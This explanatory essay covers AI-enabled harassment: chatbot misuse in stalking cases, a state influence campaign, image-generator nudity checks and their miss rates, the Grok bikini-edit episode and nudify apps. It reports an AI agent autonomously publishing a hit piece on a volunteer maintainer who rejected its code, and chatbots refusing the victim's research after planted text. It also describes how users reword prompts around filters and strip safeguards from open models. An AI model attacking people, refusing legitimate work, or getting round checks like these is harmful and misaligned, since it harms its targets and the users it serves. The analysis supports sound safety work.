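Monitoring sometimes identifies stalkers, as in a Florida case reported in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026).

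When monitoring flags someone, the company still has to act on the flag properly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, to harass her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), gives only her side, and she did not have direct access to his chat logs. She alleges that the model wrote dozens of psychological "reports" about her in the style of a clinical assessment, including one that gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He spread this material among her family, friends, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

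Doe alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated the man's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day a human reviewer decided this was a mistake, and the company restored the account. In November she reported the abuse herself. She says OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised to take action and never followed up. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and a court later found him unfit to stand trial. On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until at least 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

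If Doe is right, a better toxicity classifier would not have solved the problem, because reports in the language of clinical psychology contain few words it would flag. The company had already flagged the account for another reason, and the reviewer may have looked for evidence of mass-casualty weapons, found none and overlooked the stalking. Doe's own report to the company was the best evidence, because it showed that the target was real and wanted the harassment to stop.

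In an earlier case, James Florence, an IT professional in Massachusetts, programmed at least three chatbots to impersonate a woman he was stalking, using her name, image and personal details. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). Florence also posted fabricated sexual images of his victims.

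A company that hosts custom chatbots has a better chance of catching this kind of misuse than of catching Dadig's, because it can check a bot's instructions for a home address or phone number before the bot goes live. But Florence used 62 accounts across nearly 30 platforms, so each company had only a small part of the evidence.

### Campaigns across many accounts

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The plan included posting negative comments about her and sending politicians complaints from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. The model refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

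This case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement and banned the user's ChatGPT account. ChatGPT had edited other reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", but OpenAI does not say whether it edited the report about Takaichi.

ChatGPT refused to help the user with the plan, but the campaign apparently went ahead anyway. The user's reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models running on local machines, and OpenAI's refusals have no effect on those.

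The status report named a hashtag that the operators claimed to have launched. OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. Many of the accounts dated from late October, when the campaign was supposed to have started. One X account that used the hashtag had also posted insults about a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, which connected the two campaigns. A classifier for abusive language would probably not have flagged the original request, since editing a status report is ordinary office work.

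The same user's reports described harassment of several dissidents. Operators claimed to have posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account but could not confirm why. Operators also claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan user and filed false reports. The ChatGPT user suggested that some false reports came with AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence.

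This tactic exploits the weakness of toxicity scores. The complaint is polite and the victim's reply is angry, so an automated system may well punish the victim.

These claims may be exaggerated, since staff have an interest in looking busy to their superiors. The visible results were mostly weak. In one update, the user's unit claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. This would be a failure for political propaganda, but harassment can succeed even if only the target sees it. The reports also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely.

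OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) gives another example of how ordinary the evidence of misuse can look. People running one operation invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and used it to extract usernames and tidy up spreadsheets. A marketing agency might make the same requests. This operation praised its target, but someone could use the same tools to harass a person.

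### An agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an account called crabby-rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent that called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act online for long periods. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents were not welcome, as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

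In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours. The attack, about 1,100 words long, appeared eight hours into that period. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. This pattern suggests that software was running the account, but a person could still have typed one instruction in the eighth hour. At that stage, Shambaugh did not know whether the operator had directed the attack.

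The agent's operator later came forward and described a "social experiment". In a statement quoted on the forum Hacker News, the operator pointed to lines in the agent's instructions such as "Don't stand down", but could not say which version of the model had introduced some of them. Hacker News commenters were sceptical, and one thought it sounded like an excuse. 404 Media warns that people are overhyping such agents, and says much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for them, was clearly human.

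If the operator's account is true, nobody asked for harassment, so there was no such request to refuse. "Don't stand down" is an ordinary instruction for a program fixing stubborn bugs. The best opportunity to intervene came later, when the agent was about to publish an attack on a named person. Software could then have detected both who the target was and that the text was going public, which is far more information than a chatbot has when someone asks for a rude paragraph.

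Requiring an operator's approval before an agent publishes criticism of a named person would be better than banning all such posts, which would also block honest reviews and complaints. Approval would take the operator a few seconds and make a person responsible for the decision. But someone who runs an agent on their own computer could remove the check. Shambaugh notes that the big companies' safeguards don't cover open models on personal machines, and he wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator and hold the operator liable.

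When Shambaugh, the victim, asked several chatbots to research the incident, their safety filters often ended the chat. Readers of his blog suggested that people had planted text on the agent's pages that made Claude refuse.

### What providers publish about enforcement

OpenAI's threat reports describe how particular campaigns worked and which accounts the company banned, but these cases can't show what share of campaigns it catches. Anthropic's figures for bans and harmless responses don't separate harassment from other violations, so they don't show what share of harassment Anthropic detects either.

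Recall is hard to measure here because a company would have to know about the harassment it missed. Reviewers could read a random sample of accounts, but if one account in 100,000 belonged to a stalker, they would have to read about ten million account histories to find a hundred stalkers. Companies could also test their systems with invented harassment campaigns. That would take less work, but the result would depend on how closely the invented campaigns resembled real ones.

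Complaints from victims offer a more practical estimate of recall. If a company confirms 50 complaints in a year, and its own systems had already flagged 10 of the accounts involved, its recall for that group is 20%. The group would not be typical, because victims can complain to a chatbot company only if they know that the harasser used its chatbot. Doe knew where her ex-boyfriend's reports came from, but a woman who receives thirty insults in thirty different voices may not know that a chatbot wrote them. Still, any company that keeps records of its flags and of victims' complaints could calculate this figure now.

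## How image generators block fabricated nudes of real people

A man who wants a fabricated nude of a former colleague usually uploads her photo to an image generator and describes the change he wants. This gives the generator more evidence than a chatbot gets from a request to write insults, and the finished picture is itself harmful. A company that hosts its own generator can check the photo, the request and the result. But none of these shows whether the woman consented, so the company has to rely on clues such as nudity, apparent age and whether the face belongs to a real person.

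### Removing explicit pictures from the training data

Image generators learn from large collections of captioned pictures. Before training, developers can use a classifier to score each picture for explicit content and discard those above a threshold, so the model has fewer examples to draw on when someone asks for a nude. OpenAI used classifiers this way to reduce explicit material in the training data for its Images 2.5 models, and separately filtered the data to reduce personal information.

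A looser filter leaves explicit pictures in the training data, but a strict one also discards anatomical drawings, paintings and photos of breastfeeding, which can make the model worse at drawing bodies in general. When OpenAI filtered the data for an earlier generator, DALL·E 2, it found that the filter had removed more pictures of women than of men.

Filtering nudity out of the training data probably makes fabricated nudes rarer and less convincing, but a company can't rely on it alone. Even with a perfect filter, a model can learn about skin and body shape from beach photos and sculpture, and the user supplies the victim's face.

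### Limiting uploads of real people

Limits on photo uploads protect private people more than celebrities. A generator may have learned a film star's face from its training data, so a name in the prompt could be enough to reproduce it. It has almost certainly not learned a private person's face, so a user who wants that person's likeness has to supply a photo.

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company launched its video generator with restrictions on all video uploads and on uploads of images containing a photorealistic person. It also disabled text-to-video generation of public figures. The check for photorealistic people could mistake a waxwork or a video-game character for a person, or miss someone in the background.

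A rule against uploading photos of people causes more problems by blocking legitimate uses than by making errors. A family can't animate a photo of a grandparent, and an image editor that refused all photos of people would be useless for much of what people want to do with it. ChatGPT's image generator has been able to transform uploaded pictures since the version that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes. A service that accepts photos of people has to rely mostly on later checks to block fabricated nudes.

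### Checking the request

A prompt check screens the user's text before the generator runs and can refuse the request. It is good at catching requests that state a sexual aim, but it can also block an art student asking about Titian's nudes or a clinic making a poster about breast examinations. Bland wording gives it much less information. For example, a request to change someone's outfit is routine for a clothes shop, and whether it breaks a rule depends on the photo and the new outfit.

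For Images 2.5, OpenAI lists an additional check that analyses the uploaded photo and prompt together to find malicious edits. Anthropic's exchange classifier applies the same principle to text.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, its internal tool for applying written policies, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. OpenAI says it often launches a new model with stricter policies, then adjusts them as it learns how people use the product. Needless refusals are therefore likely to be more common in the first weeks after a launch.

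### Judging nudity, age and likeness

A nudity check gives an image a score. The free moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) accepts images as well as text and indicates which of the two triggered each category. Developers using it still have to choose a threshold. In the OpenAI forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one developer asked whether a sexual-content score of 50% meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt.

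An image classifier's score for sexual content reflects how strongly the classifier associates the picture with that category. It doesn't measure how explicit the picture is, so a clear photo of a swimsuit and a blurred photo of a sex act could both score 50%. A low threshold therefore also flags beachwear, skin rashes and Renaissance paintings. A check that looks only for bare skin will miss a degrading sexual pose in which the person is fully clothed.

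Age is harder still to judge, because a picture shows only how old someone looks. Suppose a classifier's estimates scatter around the true age with a standard deviation of three years (an invented figure). If the company treats anyone estimated to be 18 or over as an adult, it will misclassify about 37% of 17-year-olds. Raising the cut-off to 25 reduces that to about 0.4%, but about 84% of 22-year-olds and about 5% of 30-year-olds then count as possible minors.

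That tradeoff is reasonable for sexual content, because mistaking a youthful adult for a minor denies someone a picture, while mistaking a minor for an adult could produce child sexual abuse material. OpenAI takes a similar approach with Sora 2. When its classifiers detect a possible minor in an upload, it applies tighter thresholds to everything the user generates from that upload.

A likeness check tries to establish whether a face belongs to a real person. One method compares the face with a list of people, such as public figures or registered users. This can confuse lookalikes and twins, and it can't identify anyone who is not on the list. To recognise every private individual, a company would need a facial database of nearly everybody, an alarming requirement for an image generator. A cruder method assumes that any realistic face in an upload belongs to a real person. This wrongly restricts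 people who upload pictures of AI-generated models, but it protects private individuals without identifying them.

### Checking the result and matching known images

An output check examines the finished picture, so it can catch nudity that the user didn't request. For video, Sora 2's checks scan frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. Like other nudity checks, output checks have trouble with swimwear and medical images. They also run only after the company has paid for the generation.

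Hash matching compares an upload's fingerprint only with those of known images. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes software that returns a distance for each match between an upload and an index of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Hive sells moderation software and built this tool with Thorn, a child-safety organisation. OpenAI checks uploads against Thorn's list and its own.

These fingerprints can match even after small changes to a picture. One method, PDQ, reduces a picture to 256 ones and zeros. A resized copy might differ from the original in a handful of places, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half. The company chooses how many differences to allow in a match. Raising that limit catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches. If somebody adds a harmless picture to the list by mistake, the system will also flag it wherever it appears.

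Hash matching can limit the spread of a fabricated nude, but it can't stop someone making a new one. StopNCII, a service from the British charity SWGfL, lets adults create a hash, or fingerprint, of an intimate image on their own device, without sending the image to anyone, so that participating platforms can block copies. To use it, the victim has to know that the image exists and have a copy of it.

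### What the checks caught in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives unusually detailed results for these layers working together. OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke violations in every category it tracks, including violence and sexual content. An automated grader judged each picture ten times. OpenAI used the consensus, then worked out which violating pictures each layer would have caught. The thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can use tools before drawing, produced so few violations at first that OpenAI ran the prompts again to get a larger sample.

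| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating images caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violating images caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violating images missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

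In standard mode, the image layer missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt layer missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were independent, the share that both missed would be:

0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 0.029

If the two layers' errors were independent, about 20 violating images, or 2.9%, would have got past both. The actual number was 27, or 3.9%, so the errors overlapped. The prompt layer caught 78% of the violating images that the image layer caught, but only 69% (60 of 87) of those that the image layer missed.

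The evidence that the two layers tend to miss the same cases is thin, though some overlap would make sense because a borderline request often produces a borderline picture. Chance could just about explain the seven extra shared misses in standard mode. In thinking mode, the layers shared 58 misses, close to the 56 expected if they were independent. The second layer was well worth having in both modes. In standard mode, adding the prompt layer cut the misses from 87 to 27.

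Violating images got past the checks at nearly the same rate in both modes, in 0.87% of standard-mode generations and 0.84% of thinking-mode generations. The checks missed a much larger share of the violating images in thinking mode, 12.5%, but that mode produced far fewer of them because OpenAI had trained the model to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, as in the safe-completion method for text. The violations that remained may also have been harder to spot.

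OpenAI's figure of about 99% safe output is therefore correct, but it makes the checks look more effective than they are, because most of the images in the test broke no rule. The 96.1% figure is a better measure of the checks. Neither figure describes ordinary traffic, and neither is specific to sexual images, let alone to fabricated nudes of real people.

The results also don't include a false positive rate. In standard mode, the grader judged 2,427 images harmless, but OpenAI does not report how many of them the checks would have blocked. A system that blocked every image would have scored 100%. If the grader misses the same kinds of violating images as the safety model, the results will count those images as safe.

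### Images 2.5 and Sora 2

OpenAI's September card for Images 2.5 separates the results by category. It compares two new models, called Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on the same set of prompts. These are the results for sexual content:

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
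| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

Sunburst showed unsafe images at a quarter of the rate of Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the new models and the old one, in this category or any other. The percentages fit a test of about 193 prompts, which would mean that the three models showed one, two and four unsafe images. With one failure in 193, the true rate on prompts like these could easily be as high as nearly 3%.

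Sunburst responded with a safe image to 77% of prompts across all categories, but to only 10% of sexual prompts. Protection against sexual images therefore came almost entirely from blocking, so a fault in the checks could be especially harmful there.

OpenAI's card has no separate row for fabricated nudes because it puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", along with religious figures and jailbreak attempts. Sunburst showed an unsafe image for 1.64% of the prompts in that category, Flare for 1.53% and Images 2.0 for 2.08%. OpenAI warns in the same card that the new models' realism could make sexual deepfakes more convincing, so combining these results is a poor way to report on the danger.

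Readers also cannot track progress from one card to the next. In April, unsafe images got past the checks in 0.87% of Images 2.0's standard-mode generations. In September, the figure for the same model was 1.64%, most likely because OpenAI changed the test.

Images 2.6 followed on 4 November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. The September results don't cover this model, which adds animated GIFs and more precise editing. More precise editing makes it more important to catch malicious edits.

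People now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Suppose the generator produced one fabricated nude for every 100,000 of those images, or 40,000 a week. If the checks missed 3.9% of them, about 1,600 would reach users each week. The rate of attempts is an assumption, as is applying April's miss rate, but the example shows why catching 96% is not reassuring at this scale.

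The Sora 2 card comes closer to measuring how well a generator blocks fabricated nudes of real people, because it separates sexual content that uses a person's likeness from sexual content that doesn't. It also covers both missed violations and acceptable content blocked by mistake. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to break the rules, and ran them through a version of the video model without refusal training so that the checks would have many violations to catch.

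| Nudity and sexual content | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Without use of a likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| With use of a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |

The checks did better on both measures when prompts involved a real person's likeness. This may be because the two sets of prompts differed in difficulty, or because a stricter rule for real people left fewer borderline cases to judge.

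Even a small rate of wrongly blocked videos can mean that most blocks are mistakes if violations are rare. If one in every 1,000 videos using someone's likeness were sexual, a million such videos would include 1,000 violations. At these error rates, the checks would stop 984 of them and miss 16, but would also block about 24,000 harmless videos, so only about 4% of blocks would be correct. The real share is probably higher, because companies tend to choose harmless test cases that resemble violations, and most ordinary videos don't resemble them.

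### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

To block fabricated nudes of children, a company needs a classifier that can recognise abuse material nobody has catalogued. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such classifiers on the commercial market and says that platforms mostly disclose using those from Thorn and Google. In November OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier of its own, which is free to vetted organisations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the CyberTipline, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier.

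This is the first model card for any such classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free safety software that works with the classifier, so it has an interest in the launch.

OpenAI estimated that, on user-uploaded pictures, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because cutting total flags to 52% while correct flags stay the same raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. The improvement would spare reviewers a lot of distressing work, but these figures don't give the absolute precision, which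 could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

Results from companies that tried the classifier early give a better idea of its precision. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Some of the other 28% may have been known material rather than mistakes. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, though a correct flag might not always lead to one. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, but this figure measures recall, so it isn't comparable with the other two.

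*OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged Black, two and a half to four times the rate for the others. According to ROOST, the classifier also did worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video.

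Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and argue that other classifiers probably have similar ones, since researchers have long found such disparities in text and image moderation. They add that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags can't show whether skin tone is the cause. Lowering the threshold for everyone would cause more false alarms, and lowering it for one group would require software to guess a child's race. Better training data seems more promising, but companies can't collect it freely because possessing the images is a crime in most countries.

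OpenAI's system cards for its image and video generators don't break down results by race. The checks that protect adults from fabricated nudes could have a gap between races just as wide, and nobody outside the company could tell.

### Why a picture can't show consent

Two people could upload similar photos and ask for the same nude edit. One is an artist's model who wants pictures of herself for her portfolio, and the other is the man with the photo of his former colleague. The results could be almost identical, and even a classifier that judged nudity, age and likeness perfectly would give them the same scores.

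Consent is an agreement between people about a particular use, and a person can withdraw it later. Someone who agreed to a swimwear shoot has not agreed to a nude, and someone who sent a partner an intimate photo has not agreed to let the partner edit it. A company could ask the uploader to tick a box confirming permission, but a man trying to make a fake nude of a former colleague would tick it too. A signed form is little better, since the company would need to check the signature and the signer's identity.

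Sora 2 users could opt in to a feature called "cameo" to register their own likeness and control its use. OpenAI's launch safeguards were supposed to block videos of any other real person. This is a good default because it protects even people who have never heard of Sora. However, it depends on the software detecting that a face belongs to a real person, and a controlling partner could pressure someone into registering.

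Registration can establish whose face is being used and whether that person is willing to appear at all, but not whether they consent to sexual images. A woman who lets her friends put her in a video about skiing has not agreed to appear naked in one. OpenAI evidently recognised this, because it kept separate classifiers to prevent non-consensual nudity and "racy" output in videos of real people. A person would have to approve each sexual image individually, and almost no general-purpose service has a reason to offer that option.

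The simpler rule is to refuse every sexualised edit of a real person, whoever asks. The software then doesn't have to assess consent, only whether the person is real and whether the result is sexual, though both are still hard to judge. The rule also blocks legitimate requests from the artist's model, couples, adult performers and perhaps a surgeon who wants to show a patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction. Most of them can use a camera, a human retoucher or specialist software instead, whereas the former colleague has no comparable alternative once the picture is circulating. Because that harm is greater, a general-purpose image editor should adopt the stricter rule despite what legitimate users lose. A looser rule can go wrong very quickly. After Grok gained a one-click editing feature, it generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to the Center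 for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

Swimwear is the hardest case under this rule because a clothes shop may want to show a bikini on a customer's own photo, while a harasser may want the same edit of a colleague. The company running the image generator could allow bikinis on invented models but refuse to add them to uploaded photos of real people. This would be slightly less convenient for the shop but would protect the colleague much better.

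A user can also create a fake nude without uploading a photo, by describing a woman in enough detail that the generated image resembles someone he knows. A likeness check has no photo to compare the image with, and the resemblance may be obvious only to people who know her. A company can close this gap by refusing all realistic nudity, so that its software doesn't have to decide whether the person is real. But it would then refuse many more harmless requests, including those from artists who want a figure that resembles nobody.

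## Grok, nudify apps and models without filters

An image editor's safeguards protect people only if the company running it installs them and keeps them strict. In the last days of 2025, xAI, now called SpaceXSI, gave users of the social network X a photo editor that would alter pictures of strangers to show them in bikinis on request. Nudify apps, which are built to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, had been doing worse for years.

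### Sixteen days on X

On 29 December 2025, Grok's account on X gained a feature for altering photos. A user could reply to a stranger's photo, tag Grok and tell it to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, traces a surge in Grok's images to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

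On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users, which cut the number of images considerably. Critics objected that X was now charging for abuse. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* shares that objection but sees one advantage in the paywall, because paying users are easier to trace and find it harder to return with a new account after a ban. On 14 January X announced that Grok would stop editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

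Under the new limit, Grok no longer responded to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction didn't cover Grok's separate app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Earlier that month, a CIR staff member had used the website to add a bikini to a childhood photo of themselves, without logging in or proving their age.

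The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok sexualised people even after users said the subjects had not consented. Image generators usually have no evidence about consent, but here the users supplied it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the Grok platform.

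Regulators moved quickly at first. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and the British regulator Ofcom opened one into X on 12 January. Three weeks later, Ofcom determined that it had no jurisdiction over xAI itself in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom*. British law covered Grok's pictures when they appeared on X, but apparently not when someone made them on Grok's own website.

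Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, says the regulator has narrowed the case to illegal content and is still gathering evidence. Ofcom has not issued a provisional finding.

The European Commission had also not finished investigating X on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called the investigation a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules. Those rules require X to assess the risks of its services. X had filed three annual reports without mentioning Grok as a risk, and in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

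X made its most important changes within 16 days of the launch, while the British and EU investigations were still unfinished months later. Pressure from Ofcom, which contacted the company on 5 January, may have helped. But public outrage was growing at the same time, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok before X announced its limits on 14 January.

### What the estimate of 3 million counts

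The best-known figure for the episode, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), based on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised and that 101 of those probably showed children. CCDH scaled these counts up to the full total, which gave estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338.

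Those totals are far less exact than they look, especially the second. It is based on only 101 sampled images of children, each representing about 231 images on X, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The sample is large enough to estimate the 3 million total to within about 1%, or 30,000 either way.

Labelling mistakes could affect the estimates more than chance. CCDH used an AI tool to identify sexualised images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. If the tool missed 5% of sexualised images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true share would be about 67% instead of 65%, which hardly changes the total. The estimate for children is more sensitive to such mistakes because sexualised images of children are rarer. If the tool had wrongly labelled one in 400 of the other images as showing a sexualised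 child, about 50 of the 101 would be mistakes.

A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed". If reviewers checked every image the tool had flagged as showing a child, they would have removed most of the wrongly flagged ones. They would have found children the tool had missed only if they also checked the other images.

The definition of "sexualised" has a larger effect on the total. CCDH counted sexual poses and imagery of sexual fluids, but also any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Musk's picture of himself would count if it looked realistic enough, and so would an invented person in swimwear. The definition is reasonable for a study of an editor that people were using to put strangers in bikinis, but the total of 3 million is not a count of nudes.

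CCDH did not measure consent either. It ignored the prompts, so it could not separate edits of real photos from images of people Grok had invented. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, still calls all 3 million images non-consensual.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, provides the best indirect evidence on consent. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, about 93% were replies to someone else's post, and at least a quarter asked for an image. Even if all the posts that weren't replies asked for an image, over 70% of image requests must have been replies to someone else. That strongly suggests that most people in the edited photos hadn't asked for the edit, though some of the posts being replied to would have shown a celebrity, or nobody at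 all.

Bouchaud and *The New York Times* also made their own counts of Grok's images:

| Count | Images examined | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December | Sexualised images of anyone, including swimwear | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
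| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None |

The newspaper's total is lower mainly because it counted only women and made a deliberately conservative estimate. Its slightly shorter period explains little, since applying its 41% share to CCDH's 4.6 million images would still give only 1.9 million. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, which implies that about 43% of all images showed women in minimal clothing. That is close to the newspaper's 41%, so the safest summary is probably that roughly two in five of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women.

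The counts of children agree less well. Bouchaud's software picked out the 2% of images in which someone appeared to be 18 or younger, and a manual check found 30 girls or young women in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%, and would scale up to about 7,000 images instead of 23,000. Bouchaud's sample mostly predates the surge and uses a narrower category, so the two counts don't contradict each other. But Vergnolle's statement that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse is too strong, because 23,000 is the middle of CCDH's range and CCDH's definition includes swimwear. Even the lower figure would mean thousands of sexualised images of children in under two weeks.

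### Whether blocking phrases would have helped

CIR analysed 1,625 editing requests that people sent Grok in one hour on 7 January. About 72% were for pictures of women, and 98% of those were sexualised. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording, much of it apparently copied and pasted. CIR concludes that blocking key phrases could have stemmed the abuse quickly, with little effect on other users.

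The first part of that claim is plausible, but the figure of one half is probably too high. CIR says restrictions on X's data forced it to collect requests by keyword, and a keyword search will turn up requests that resemble one another. The sample may have missed people who phrased their requests unusually. Bouchaud also found users addressing Grok in Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese, so X would have needed a list of phrases for each language.

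A block that stopped half of the sexualised images would still have left about 1.5 million, based on CCDH's figure of 3 million. Some users would also have changed their wording to get around it. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were already using to make sexual images of children.

Still, many of the people involved were probably casual users, who are the easiest to deter because someone pasting in a joke they have just seen may well give up at the first refusal. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 accounts, or about 2.4 each, though the real average was higher because the sample was incomplete.

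CIR didn't test how many innocent requests a phrase block would stop, because it collected no sample of them. The block would certainly have stopped some requests from a swimwear shop. Such mistakes matter less if the editor is supposed to refuse all sexualised edits of real people anyway. A phrase list would have been an easy first measure on launch day, but catching the leotards required checking the finished picture.

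CIR also notes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which do filter, were "far less visibly abused at scale". This comparison covers only visible abuse. Grok posted its results in public, whereas a fake nude made in a private chat becomes visible only if someone shares it.

### Nudify apps and altered models

Someone whom ChatGPT refuses can go to a nudify site. Registering takes only an email address, and the first few pictures are free, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026). Ten leading sites together had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including over 6 million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

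Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis tested ten of the most popular nudify sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman. Eight removed some of her clothes, and six undressed her completely without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard they found was a box for users to tick to confirm they had consent. A site could in theory have allowed the edit because it recognised that the woman was AI-generated, but nothing in the test suggests that any of them checked.

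Nudify apps can run open-weight image models on rented computers, so they don't need the cooperation of OpenAI or Google. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out its filter and train the model further on explicit pictures or on photos of one person. People share the results as small add-on files, which others can use without knowing how to make them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants targeted women.

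### Removing nudity from a model

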